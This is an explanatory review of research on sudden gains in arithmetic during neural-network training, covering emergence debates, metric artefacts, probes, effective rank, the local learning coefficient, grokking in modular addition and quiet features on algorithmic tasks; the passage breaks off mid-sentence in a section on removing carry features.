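# Sudden gains in arithmetic during language-model training, and whether internal representations show them

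## How sudden gains and internal changes are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. On average, these predictions improve gradually during training, but particular skills can improve suddenly. A network may fail at adding three-digit numbers for most of its training and then, within a short stretch, start getting most of the sums right. Researchers have recorded such sudden gains in small networks trained only on sums and in language models trained on general text, and many have looked inside the networks for an accompanying change.

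Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that if a little extra training can bring a new capability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. An internal change that reliably came before the new capability would be a useful warning. Whether researchers find such a change depends a good deal on what they measure and how often.

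### Training and the inside of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single digits. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a batch of text. For a single token, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51, and a probability of 0.98 gives about 0.02. The training program then adjusts the weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers, so that the loss falls slightly. Each such update is a training step, and a saved copy of the weights at a given step is a checkpoint. Most of what researchers know about how skills arise comes from going back and testing saved checkpoints.

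This procedure doesn't treat arithmetic differently from other text. If a web page contains "15 + 23 = 38", the model lowers its loss by putting a high probability on "38". But sums make up a tiny share of general text, so a model can go from failing at them to succeeding with little effect on its average loss. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out sudden gains in arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the smooth curve is the sum of many abrupt gains that happen at different times.

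Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector through attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, and draws on earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. Feed-forward blocks then transform the vector at each position separately. In a model that adds numbers well, one might expect an attention head to fetch the tens digits of both numbers when the model is about to produce the tens digit of the answer, and a feed-forward block to combine them.

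### Three things called emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Arithmetic was one of their leading examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. Each score comes from a separate, finished model, so the results don't show when during training the 13-billion-parameter model acquired the skill.

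A sudden gain during one training run is a different observation, because every point comes from the same network and the horizontal axis is the training step. Researchers can compare the timing of a gain with the timing of an internal change only in this setting.

Grokking is a narrower case still, in which a small network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, memorises them, and much later shows a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples. Ordinary language-model training differs in the size of the dataset, the number of passes over it and the pressure towards small weights. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to it. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares grokking with the jump across model sizes because the curves look alike, but similar curves are weak evidence of a common cause.

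A better argument for connecting model size with training time comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). It plots test scores at intermediate checkpoints against the model's loss and finds that scores rise above guessing once the loss drops below a certain level. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, takes this to mean that loss predicts abilities better than parameter count does. On this view, larger models have the skill because they reach the necessary loss in training, and the jump across sizes follows from a jump during training.

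### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied to Wei and colleagues that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually report exact-match accuracy, the share of problems on which the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that errors are independent. Then the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit:

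| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong digits falls linearly as p rises. Exact-match accuracy hardly changes as p goes from 0.3 to 0.6, then gains 51 points as p goes from 0.6 to 0.9. A small test makes this gain look even more sudden. At p = 0.3, a model would most likely get none of 100 problems right. That score looks like complete inability, even though the model gets 30% of digits right, compared with the 10% it would get by guessing.

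Schaeffer and colleagues derived the argument for models of increasing size, but it applies equally to a single training run. Since p is the exponential of minus the loss on a digit, exact-match accuracy is roughly exp(−L × loss). A loss that falls smoothly with training steps can therefore produce a steep rise in accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on outputs of the GPT-3 family for two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance rose sharply on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, performance improved gradually. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92%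 of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice score with no partial credit.

The arithmetic evidence comes from the only four GPT-3 models available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and four points can't show much about how smooth a curve is. The assumption that errors in different digits are independent is also false, as noted in a footnote to the paper. If errors always occurred together, a model that gets each digit right with probability p = 0.6 would get the whole answer right 60% of the time instead of 8%, and the artificial jump would disappear. Real errors are presumably somewhere between independent and always occurring together, since one missed carry can make more than one digit wrong.

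Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match might make steady progress look like a jump. They measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found it improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed many of those cases to the multiple-choice score. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei later argued that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. Smooth scores would be useful if they allowed someone to predict the jump in exact match, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they did. Windows on Theory compares the situation to an athlete whose jump height increases steadily but who either clears a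 one-metre hurdle or doesn't. Many real tasks are also pass-or-fail because they need several things to go right at once.

Some jumps also appear to survive a change of metric. Wei shows a large kink in the loss itself on one BIG-Bench task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that the probability of the correct choice shows the same tipping point as accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exams. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin says more generally that jumps remain in the literature even with continuous metrics and one-step predictions.

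The two sides are partly answering different questions. Exact match is the right measure of whether a model can do arithmetic for a user, but a jump in exact match alone is no evidence that anything inside the model changed abruptly. The choice of measure also affects when the gain appears. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found across eight tasks that log-probability crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. A well-documented case therefore needs both an exact score and a graded one, such as digit-by-digit accuracy or the loss on the answer.

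### Measures of internal change

**Linear probes.** *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For addition, a researcher might collect the hidden state h at the equals sign for a thousand sums and fit a linear classifier, ŷ = softmax(Wh + b), to predict the tens digit of the answer. If the probe succeeds on sums it hasn't seen, a single linear map can extract the digit from h, but this doesn't establish that later layers use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

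A probe can also succeed when the model has not computed the sum. The digits of both numbers are in the input, so a flexible enough probe could add them itself. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe linear, or by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is called selectivity. Comparing checkpoints requires training a new probe for each one. Barez and colleagues explain that the directions that carry a piece of information can drift during training, so an old probe may fail on a newer checkpoint that still holds the information.

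**Fourier features** are periodic components in a model's representation of numbers. A number n has a component with period T if its representation contains cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which together place n on a circle. With period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 land on the same point, so this component encodes the last digit. A network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. To look for such features, researchers take the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, treat each coordinate as a signal, and check its Fourier spectrum for peaks. A peak at period 10 shows that the embeddings distinguish last digits. As with probes, researchers need a further experiment to show that the model uses this information to add, and a model that adds by another method may show no peak.

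**Effective rank.** This measure requires no guess about the method. Stack the hidden states for a set of examples into a matrix, one row per example, and compute its singular values σᵢ, which measure the size of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. Then divide each by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

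The effective rank is k if the data spread equally over k directions, and 1 if they lie along a single direction. Values in between need not be whole numbers. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.562 and an effective rank of about 1.75.

The same name is used for two calculations. *RankMe* (2022), which gave the measure its usual name, normalises the singular values, as does Billa. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives more weight to the largest directions. In the example, the squares are 9 and 1, so the proportions become 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank drops to about 1.38. One can compare the shapes of curves from the two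 groups, with care, but not their values. *RankMe* recommends comparing only different runs of one method.

Effective rank takes little compute to measure, and it can show a reorganisation that nobody thought to look for. But it doesn't show what the directions it counts represent, so a rise might come from a newly learned carry or from something unrelated to arithmetic.

The **local learning coefficient** describes the loss around the model's current weights instead of its hidden states. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum and ask how fast their volume V shrinks as ε does. In the simplest case V is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights, so that V is an area, and ε becomes sixteen times smaller. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the area also becomes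 sixteen times smaller, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area only halves, so λ = 1/4. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much, which Lau and colleagues interpret as a simpler solution.

Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate λ. They make small, noisy updates to the weights while pulling them back towards the starting point, and record how far the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on the strength of this pull and on other settings. The theory also assumes a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be at one. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence so far to be largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in the curve to events they already know about and no one has yet used it to predict a transition.

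Unlike the measures above, **activation patching** intervenes in the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this standard intervention. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "12 + 34 =", and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on "12 + 35 =", but replaces the output of one attention head with the saved value. If the model's answer shifts from 47 towards 46, that head carries information about the digit that differs between the prompts.

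Patching tests different things depending on the direction of copying. Copying a component's value from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. If a digit of the answer depends on two heads together, restoring either head alone does nothing, but breaking either one makes the digit wrong. If the two heads are interchangeable, restoring either one is enough, and breaking only one does nothing. Some models also have backup heads that take over when the main one fails, so the main head looks less important than it is. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt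 can lead to different conclusions.

Researchers can also patch between checkpoints by copying a vector from a later checkpoint into an earlier one and testing whether the earlier one gains the skill. A positive result is informative, but a negative one is harder to interpret. The format of internal representations drifts during training, which also makes old probes fail, so the earlier checkpoint may be unable to use the later checkpoint's vector.

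### The Pythia models and the spacing of checkpoints

Most companies publish only the final weights of a model. Much of the research on how skills develop during ordinary language-model training therefore relies on Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built for such studies. The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two models of each size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and the other on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

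Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one of the untrained network, ten from early training (at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps after that. This is a lot by the standards of the field, but the spacing still limits any claim that a gain was sudden. If a model fails at step 30,000 and succeeds at step 31,000, the gain could have taken anywhere from one step to a thousand, and the model trained on about two billion tokens in between. If an internal change occurs in the same interval, researchers can't tell from these checkpoints whether it came before or after the gain. The gaps are wider in studies that use only some of the checkpoints.

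Plotting training steps on a logarithmic scale, as many authors do, can also make a gradual gain look sudden. On an axis from step 1 to step 143,000, everything after step 70,000 takes up about 6% of the width, so a rise that lasted that half of the run looks abrupt.

### Questions for every case

Whether an internal change comes before, with or after a gain depends on how each is dated. Both can be gradual, so researchers have to choose a threshold for each. Billa counts a skill as acquired when accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row, which is a sensible guard against noise. Using log-probability would date the gain earlier, so an internal change that seemed to come before the gain could instead come after it. When no internal change appears, the measure may have been too coarse or the checkpoints too far apart.

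An internal change that comes before a gain in addition may not be specific to addition. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of hidden states goes through a similar sequence of falls and rises in all the model families they followed, starting with a rapid collapse near the beginning of training. This collapse comes before every skill the model learns later, and it occurs whether or not the model ever learns to add. A useful precursor of addition should help predict when, or whether, the model will learn it. Researchers can check whether a change is specific to addition by taking the same measurement on unrelated text and on models that never learn to add.

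To test whether an internal change causes a sudden gain, researchers have to intervene during training. Patching or removing a component in a finished model shows what that model relies on, but not whether the component's formation produced the gain. In what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times, varying a single factor, and compare the resulting models. If blocking an attention pattern from forming delays the gain, while an equally disruptive change elsewhere in the network does not, that is strong evidence that the pattern helps cause the gain. These experiments take a lot of compute in large models, and few of the arithmetic cases have been tested this way.

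## Modular addition: generalisation long after memorisation

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock adds modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Small networks trained on such sums can show grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples. Researchers have worked out the algorithm that the finished networks use, so they can look for its parts in earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where this approach has worked most completely.

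### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They trained each network on some cells of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 follows 11 or shares a digit with 42.

In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of the training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000. Accuracy on the unseen half came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The final rise looks like a jump on the usual plot because the step axis is logarithmic, but it could have taken up to nine tenths of the run. This run is therefore weak evidence that the gain was sudden, although the delay is remarkable.

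The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the cells, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it roughly five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together.

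Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, also more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to the training. Power and colleagues had turned it off in their best-known run to show how late generalisation can begin. When they plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition, the numbers sometimes formed a circle.

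### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the circle in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer to add modulo 113, using one layer with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. The input was two numbers followed by an equals sign, where the network predicted the answer. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (about 3,830) and tested on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass over the data. Weight decay was strong, with a coefficient of 1. The network soon got every training example right, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

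The network uses Fourier features, which represent numbers as angles. For a whole-number frequency k, it assigns the number n an angle of 360° × k × n / 113. Adding 113 to n adds k full turns, which gives the same angle, so the network gets the remainder without a separate step. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each unit adds 44.6°, and the calculation runs as follows.

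1. The embeddings place 100 at 140.2° and 20 at 172.0°, ignoring full turns. They store each angle as a cosine and a sine: −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and −0.990 and 0.139 for 20.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward block combine these values using the identities for the sum of two angles. The cosine of the sum is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.67, and the sine is (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) = −0.74. These belong to the angle 312.2°.
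3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between 312.2° and the angle of c. The angle of 7 is also 312.2°, so 7 gets the highest possible score, 1.

One frequency isn't enough in practice. Eight units at 44.6° make almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 15 scores −0.99. Adding the scores from all five frequencies separates the right answer from its rivals:

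| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The table weights the frequencies equally. The real network weights them somewhat unequally and multiplies all the scores by a large factor, so the right answer's higher score becomes a probability near 1.

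The second step needs products of cosines and sines. A transformer has no explicit operation for this, but an attention head multiplies an attention weight by the vector it copies. If both vary sinusoidally with the inputs, the result contains the required products. Two of the four heads worked roughly this way, while the other two mostly amplified the embeddings. Of the 512 neurons, 433 approximately computed a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

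Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing parts of the output. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

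### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures of the growth of the circuit, which is the set of weights that carries out the algorithm. Both start by using a Fourier transform to split the network's scores for every candidate answer on every possible sum into waves.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit alone can do the sums.

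**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if memorisation is enough for the network to answer those examples correctly, and it rises as the network relies more on the circuit.

The two measures divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
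| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, training loss is already low and test loss is still high. Both hardly change while the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the circuit. In the other four networks, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later stages varied.

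Test accuracy stays low because memorisation also contributes to the output, adding what amounts to random noise on sums outside the training set. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and the noise shifts every candidate by about 5 points. With 112 wrong candidates, one of them will nearly always score higher than the right answer. If the lead then grows to 6 and the noise shrinks to 1, the right answer will nearly always score highest. Accuracy can therefore go from close to zero to close to 100% as the lead overtakes the noise, even if both change smoothly. Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing the noise. When they kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on the sums rose earlier than it did in the intact network.

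Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to exact-match scoring doesn't explain away the sudden gain in this case. The answer is a single token, so the network doesn't have to get several digits right at once, and the test loss, a graded measure, also drops suddenly. Performance on unseen sums changes quickly even though the circuit behind it has been growing for thousands of epochs.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the same network's embeddings and output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which is close to looking for peaks in a Fourier spectrum. This concentration rose sharply during cleanup, at the same time as the gain. A researcher who had only that curve would conclude that the internal change accompanied the gain, and would miss the circuit's earlier growth.

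### Why the network waits

Weight decay may explain the switch. A memorising solution needs more weight for each additional training example, while the trigonometric algorithm needs about the same amount however many examples there are. Once the circuit works, the network can keep its training loss low with smaller weights by dropping the memorised answers. The sum of squared weights did fall during circuit formation, and fell faster during cleanup.

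This account also explains the effect of dataset size. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30–50% of the sums. With 60% or more, the network generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it hadn't generalised by epoch 40,000. With modulus 401, where 30% of the table is far more data, the delay disappeared. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed the idea of competing circuits and used it to predict two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on a smaller dataset.

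The jump came earlier with stronger weight decay. It came after about 3,000 epochs with a coefficient of 3, and after about 20,000 with a coefficient of 0.3 (these figures match the paper's plot, but one sentence in its text swaps them). A tenfold increase in weight decay therefore shortened the delay about sevenfold. This roughly agrees with *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, a mathematical analysis in which training first fits the data quickly and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights, over a time inversely proportional to the weight decay. The analysis assumes very weak weight decay and a simplified form of training, so the agreement may be partly luck.

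Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised, and excluded loss didn't rise. The famous run of Power and colleagues did generalise without regularisation. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect. The delay is not a fixed property of arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, they did so by controlling the size of the weights at the start of training.

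### Does the local learning coefficient predict the jump?

The local learning coefficient, an estimate of a solution's complexity, can be used without knowing the algorithm, unlike restricted loss and excluded loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), earlier titled *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, applied it to modular addition. A basin is a region of weight settings around a low-loss solution.

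The theory compares basins by their free energy, approximately nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L the training loss and λ the local learning coefficient. If a memorising and a generalising solution fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy, and a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour it. Because n is fixed throughout a training run, the formula does not predict when the network will move from one basin to the other, and Cullen and colleagues leave the timing to experiment.

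They used a two-layer network that has no attention and squares its hidden values, and repeated their main experiment, with modulus 53, from 100 random starts. The coefficient rose to a peak before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. They estimated the coefficient using only the training examples, where accuracy had long since stopped changing. The pattern also held for other moduli, network widths and training settings.

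On average, then, the peak comes before the jump. Cullen and colleagues still claim only that the coefficient "tracks" generalisation, and Billa also reads the result as tracking rather than prediction. That seems right, because the coefficient closely follows the loss on unseen examples, which in grokking also rises and then falls. Anyone with a held-out test set therefore already has much the same signal. Forecasting the jump would require recognising the peak during training and showing that the delay between the two is reasonably constant. Cullen and colleagues did not test whether either is possible. A measure of the loss's average curvature that takes less compute peaked at about the same time, so the early signal isn't unique to the local learning coefficient.

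The paper's theory doesn't settle the direction of the change either, so the evidence that λ drops is the measured curve. For modulus p and K hidden units, the paper's formulas put λ at no more than pK/2 for memorisation and at K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising solution. The second value is always larger, although it should be smaller if the basin account is right. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first formula holds one layer of weights fixed, and Cullen and colleagues note that trained networks may have a λ below the second value.

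### Collapsing dimensionality, and what happens when it is forced

In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) studied the geometry of hidden states by measuring their effective dimensionality, which is related to effective rank. Effective dimensionality is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For data with singular values of 3 and 1, the eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the effective dimensionality is 100/82, or about 1.22. The main experiments trained a small feed-forward network without attention on 30% of the sums modulo 97.

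Effective dimensionality stayed high for most of training and then collapsed close to the jump in test accuracy. The collapse was strongest in the deepest hidden layer, while the shallow layers changed little. Kazanskii states that the collapse consistently came before generalisation, but the supporting figures are for a different event, when the dimensionality of the deepest layer first fell below half of its initial value. That happened at about step 19,000 on average, and generalisation followed at about step 283,000.

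A halving of dimensionality 264,000 steps before generalisation is a poor warning, and may only reflect the general reorganisation that networks go through early in training. Kazanskii counted a network as generalising only once its test accuracy had exceeded 99.9% of its training accuracy for 100 steps. This criterion marks the end of the rise in test accuracy, so it makes the lead look longer. The timing analysis also left out the one run of five that never generalised. If dimensionality halved in that run too, the halving doesn't distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't.

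Unlike most researchers, Kazanskii intervened during training. After 2,000 steps, a penalty was added for any variance in the hidden states outside a chosen number of leading directions. The mean time to generalise fell from 362,000 steps to 6,900, a factor of 52. The speedup was about 39-fold on division and 23-fold on permutations.

Those factors depend on a slow baseline. The ordinary networks used a weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0, with no geometric penalty, cut the average to about 27,000 steps, and the penalty is about four times faster than that. In small transformers, the penalty was 1.5 to 2 times faster than the baseline. In wider transformers, it hurt generalisation. At width 128, all five ordinary runs generalised, but only one of five did so with the penalty, although Kazanskii hadn't retuned the penalty's settings for the larger width.

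The experiments show that changing the geometry of hidden states can change when a network generalises. They are less convincing as evidence that low dimensionality itself causes generalisation. Networks generalised as quickly with a limit of 64 directions as with a limit of 16, and limits of 8 or fewer gave slower and more erratic results, whereas one might expect tighter limits to work better if low dimensionality were the cause. The penalty may instead help because it discourages memorisation, as weight decay does. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an equally strong penalty that leaves dimensionality alone, which would help to separate the two explanations.

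### How far this carries to language models

The strongest evidence here for an internal change before a gain comes from restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues designed both measures after they had reverse-engineered the trained network, because they needed to know the algorithm and which frequencies the network would end up using. They also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value. This gave broadly similar curves and didn't require knowing the final frequencies, so someone could monitor a new network on the same task while it trains. But Nanda and colleagues had no threshold at which the jump should follow, and they say they can't predict its timing.

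Researchers usually don't know in advance which algorithm a language model uses for arithmetic. The model has to handle numbers of different lengths, written in base ten and mixed with other text, and it may combine several methods. Fourier features also appear in models trained on text, where they grow smoothly during training. But finding them doesn't reveal the rest of the circuit, and restricted loss was informative for modular addition because the rest of the circuit was known. Nanda and colleagues suggest that parts of a mechanism found in small models could guide measurements in larger ones, but they leave open whether their method will scale.

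The training data differ just as much. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment had seen the same 3,830 or so sums about 10,000 times by the time it generalised. A model that sees each example only once has little opportunity to memorise, so it has no memorised solution to clean up. They tested this with ordinary five-digit addition, which has about 10 billion possible pairs. When the network received fresh random sums at every step, training and test loss fell together and there was no grokking. When they restricted it to 700 sums, test loss again fell long after training loss.

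The gains on fresh data were still abrupt. The loss fell in several steps, each as the network learned one of the six tokens of the answer. One of these drops didn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. So a small, repeated dataset is necessary for the delay between memorisation and generalisation, but a network can make sudden gains without one. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this is because the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. On this view, improving one part barely lowers the loss while the others are rough, but lowers it more as the others improve. They report no internal measurements of the five-digit network that could test this idea.

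## Loss plateaus on algorithmic tasks: what is learned before the drop

A network's loss can also plateau, or hardly change for a stretch of training, when the network never sees the same problem twice. Its loss on the training examples is then practically the same as its loss on new ones, so during a plateau its answers aren't improving on either. The network may still be learning something useful internally.

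In an early case, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The loss plateaued, then suddenly fell almost to its best value, although the training settings stayed the same. Before the drop, the network only copied the incomplete matrix. Afterwards, it predicted the missing entries accurately, and its attention heads showed patterns that made sense for the task. Later experiments on sums tracked the network's internals more closely during the plateau.

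### Carries that appear before the loss falls

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers on ten problems with well-known algorithms, including adding and multiplying binary numbers, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They did 18,544 training runs, none of which went through its data more than once.

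The main curves from Naidu and colleagues show the lowest loss that any run reached with a given amount of computation, so each curve combines separate runs. On six of the ten tasks, the curve had a slow phase, in which extra computation reduced the loss little or not at all, and then a fast phase, in which the loss fell steeply. The loss on addition stayed roughly constant before dropping to almost zero, while the loss on multiplication declined gradually at first. Naidu and colleagues found the same two phases within individual runs, although the logarithmic step axis of those plots makes late drops look more sudden than they were.

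They then looked for the intermediate results that a person would need. The networks read and wrote binary numbers with the lowest bit first, so 3 + 1 becomes 110 + 100 and the answer is 0010:

1. The lowest bits are 1 and 1, which make 2. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. The next bits are 1 and 0, which make 2 with the carry. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The next bits are 0 and 0, which make 1 with the carry. Write 1 and carry 0.
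4. Only the carry is left. Write 0.

At each answer bit, Naidu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the carry needed for the next bit. In this example, the correct predictions are 1, 1 and 0. They trained a separate probe for every position and layer on 10,000 new sums, kept the best layer for each position, and compared the results with those from probes on untrained networks.

The probes began to beat that baseline while the loss on the answers was still flat. Carries near the start of the answer became readable first. Naidu and colleagues use "quiet features" to mean intermediate results that appear during the slow phase, and "loud features" to mean those that appear during or after the drop. In the largest-sum task, for example, the sign of the previous number (negative or not) was a quiet feature, and the largest sum that could end at the current number was a loud one.

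Naidu and colleagues suggest that quiet features don't lower the loss because the tasks are all-or-nothing. In binary addition, for example, the next answer bit depends on three bits, the two input bits and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that has the carry and only one input bit has to guess, because the missing bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely. Its loss on that answer bit stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as with no information. Once the third bit is available, the loss can fall to zero.

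However, a probe may be able to read the carry even if the network hasn't computed it. Suppose the input bits at some position are x and y and the answer bit is z. The carry to the next position is 1 exactly when x + y − z is at least 1. In the first step above, 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so there is a carry, and in the third, 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so there isn't. The probe reads the hidden state at z, which already contains z, so a linear probe could work out the carry itself as soon as attention brings x and y to that position. Comparing against an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network hasn't learned which bits to attend to. The probe's early success may mean that the network had made progress before the drop by learning which bits to attend to, but had not yet learned how to add them.

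The timings are also not directly comparable, because the probe curves show the beginning, middle and end of the answer separately, while the task loss averages over all of it. A network that learned to predict one early bit of a 17-bit answer would reduce its average loss by only about 6%.

### Removing the carry

To test whether the networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them. A probe has a direction w and an offset b, and it is undecided when w·h + b = 0, where h is the hidden state. They replaced h with the nearest point at which the probe is undecided:

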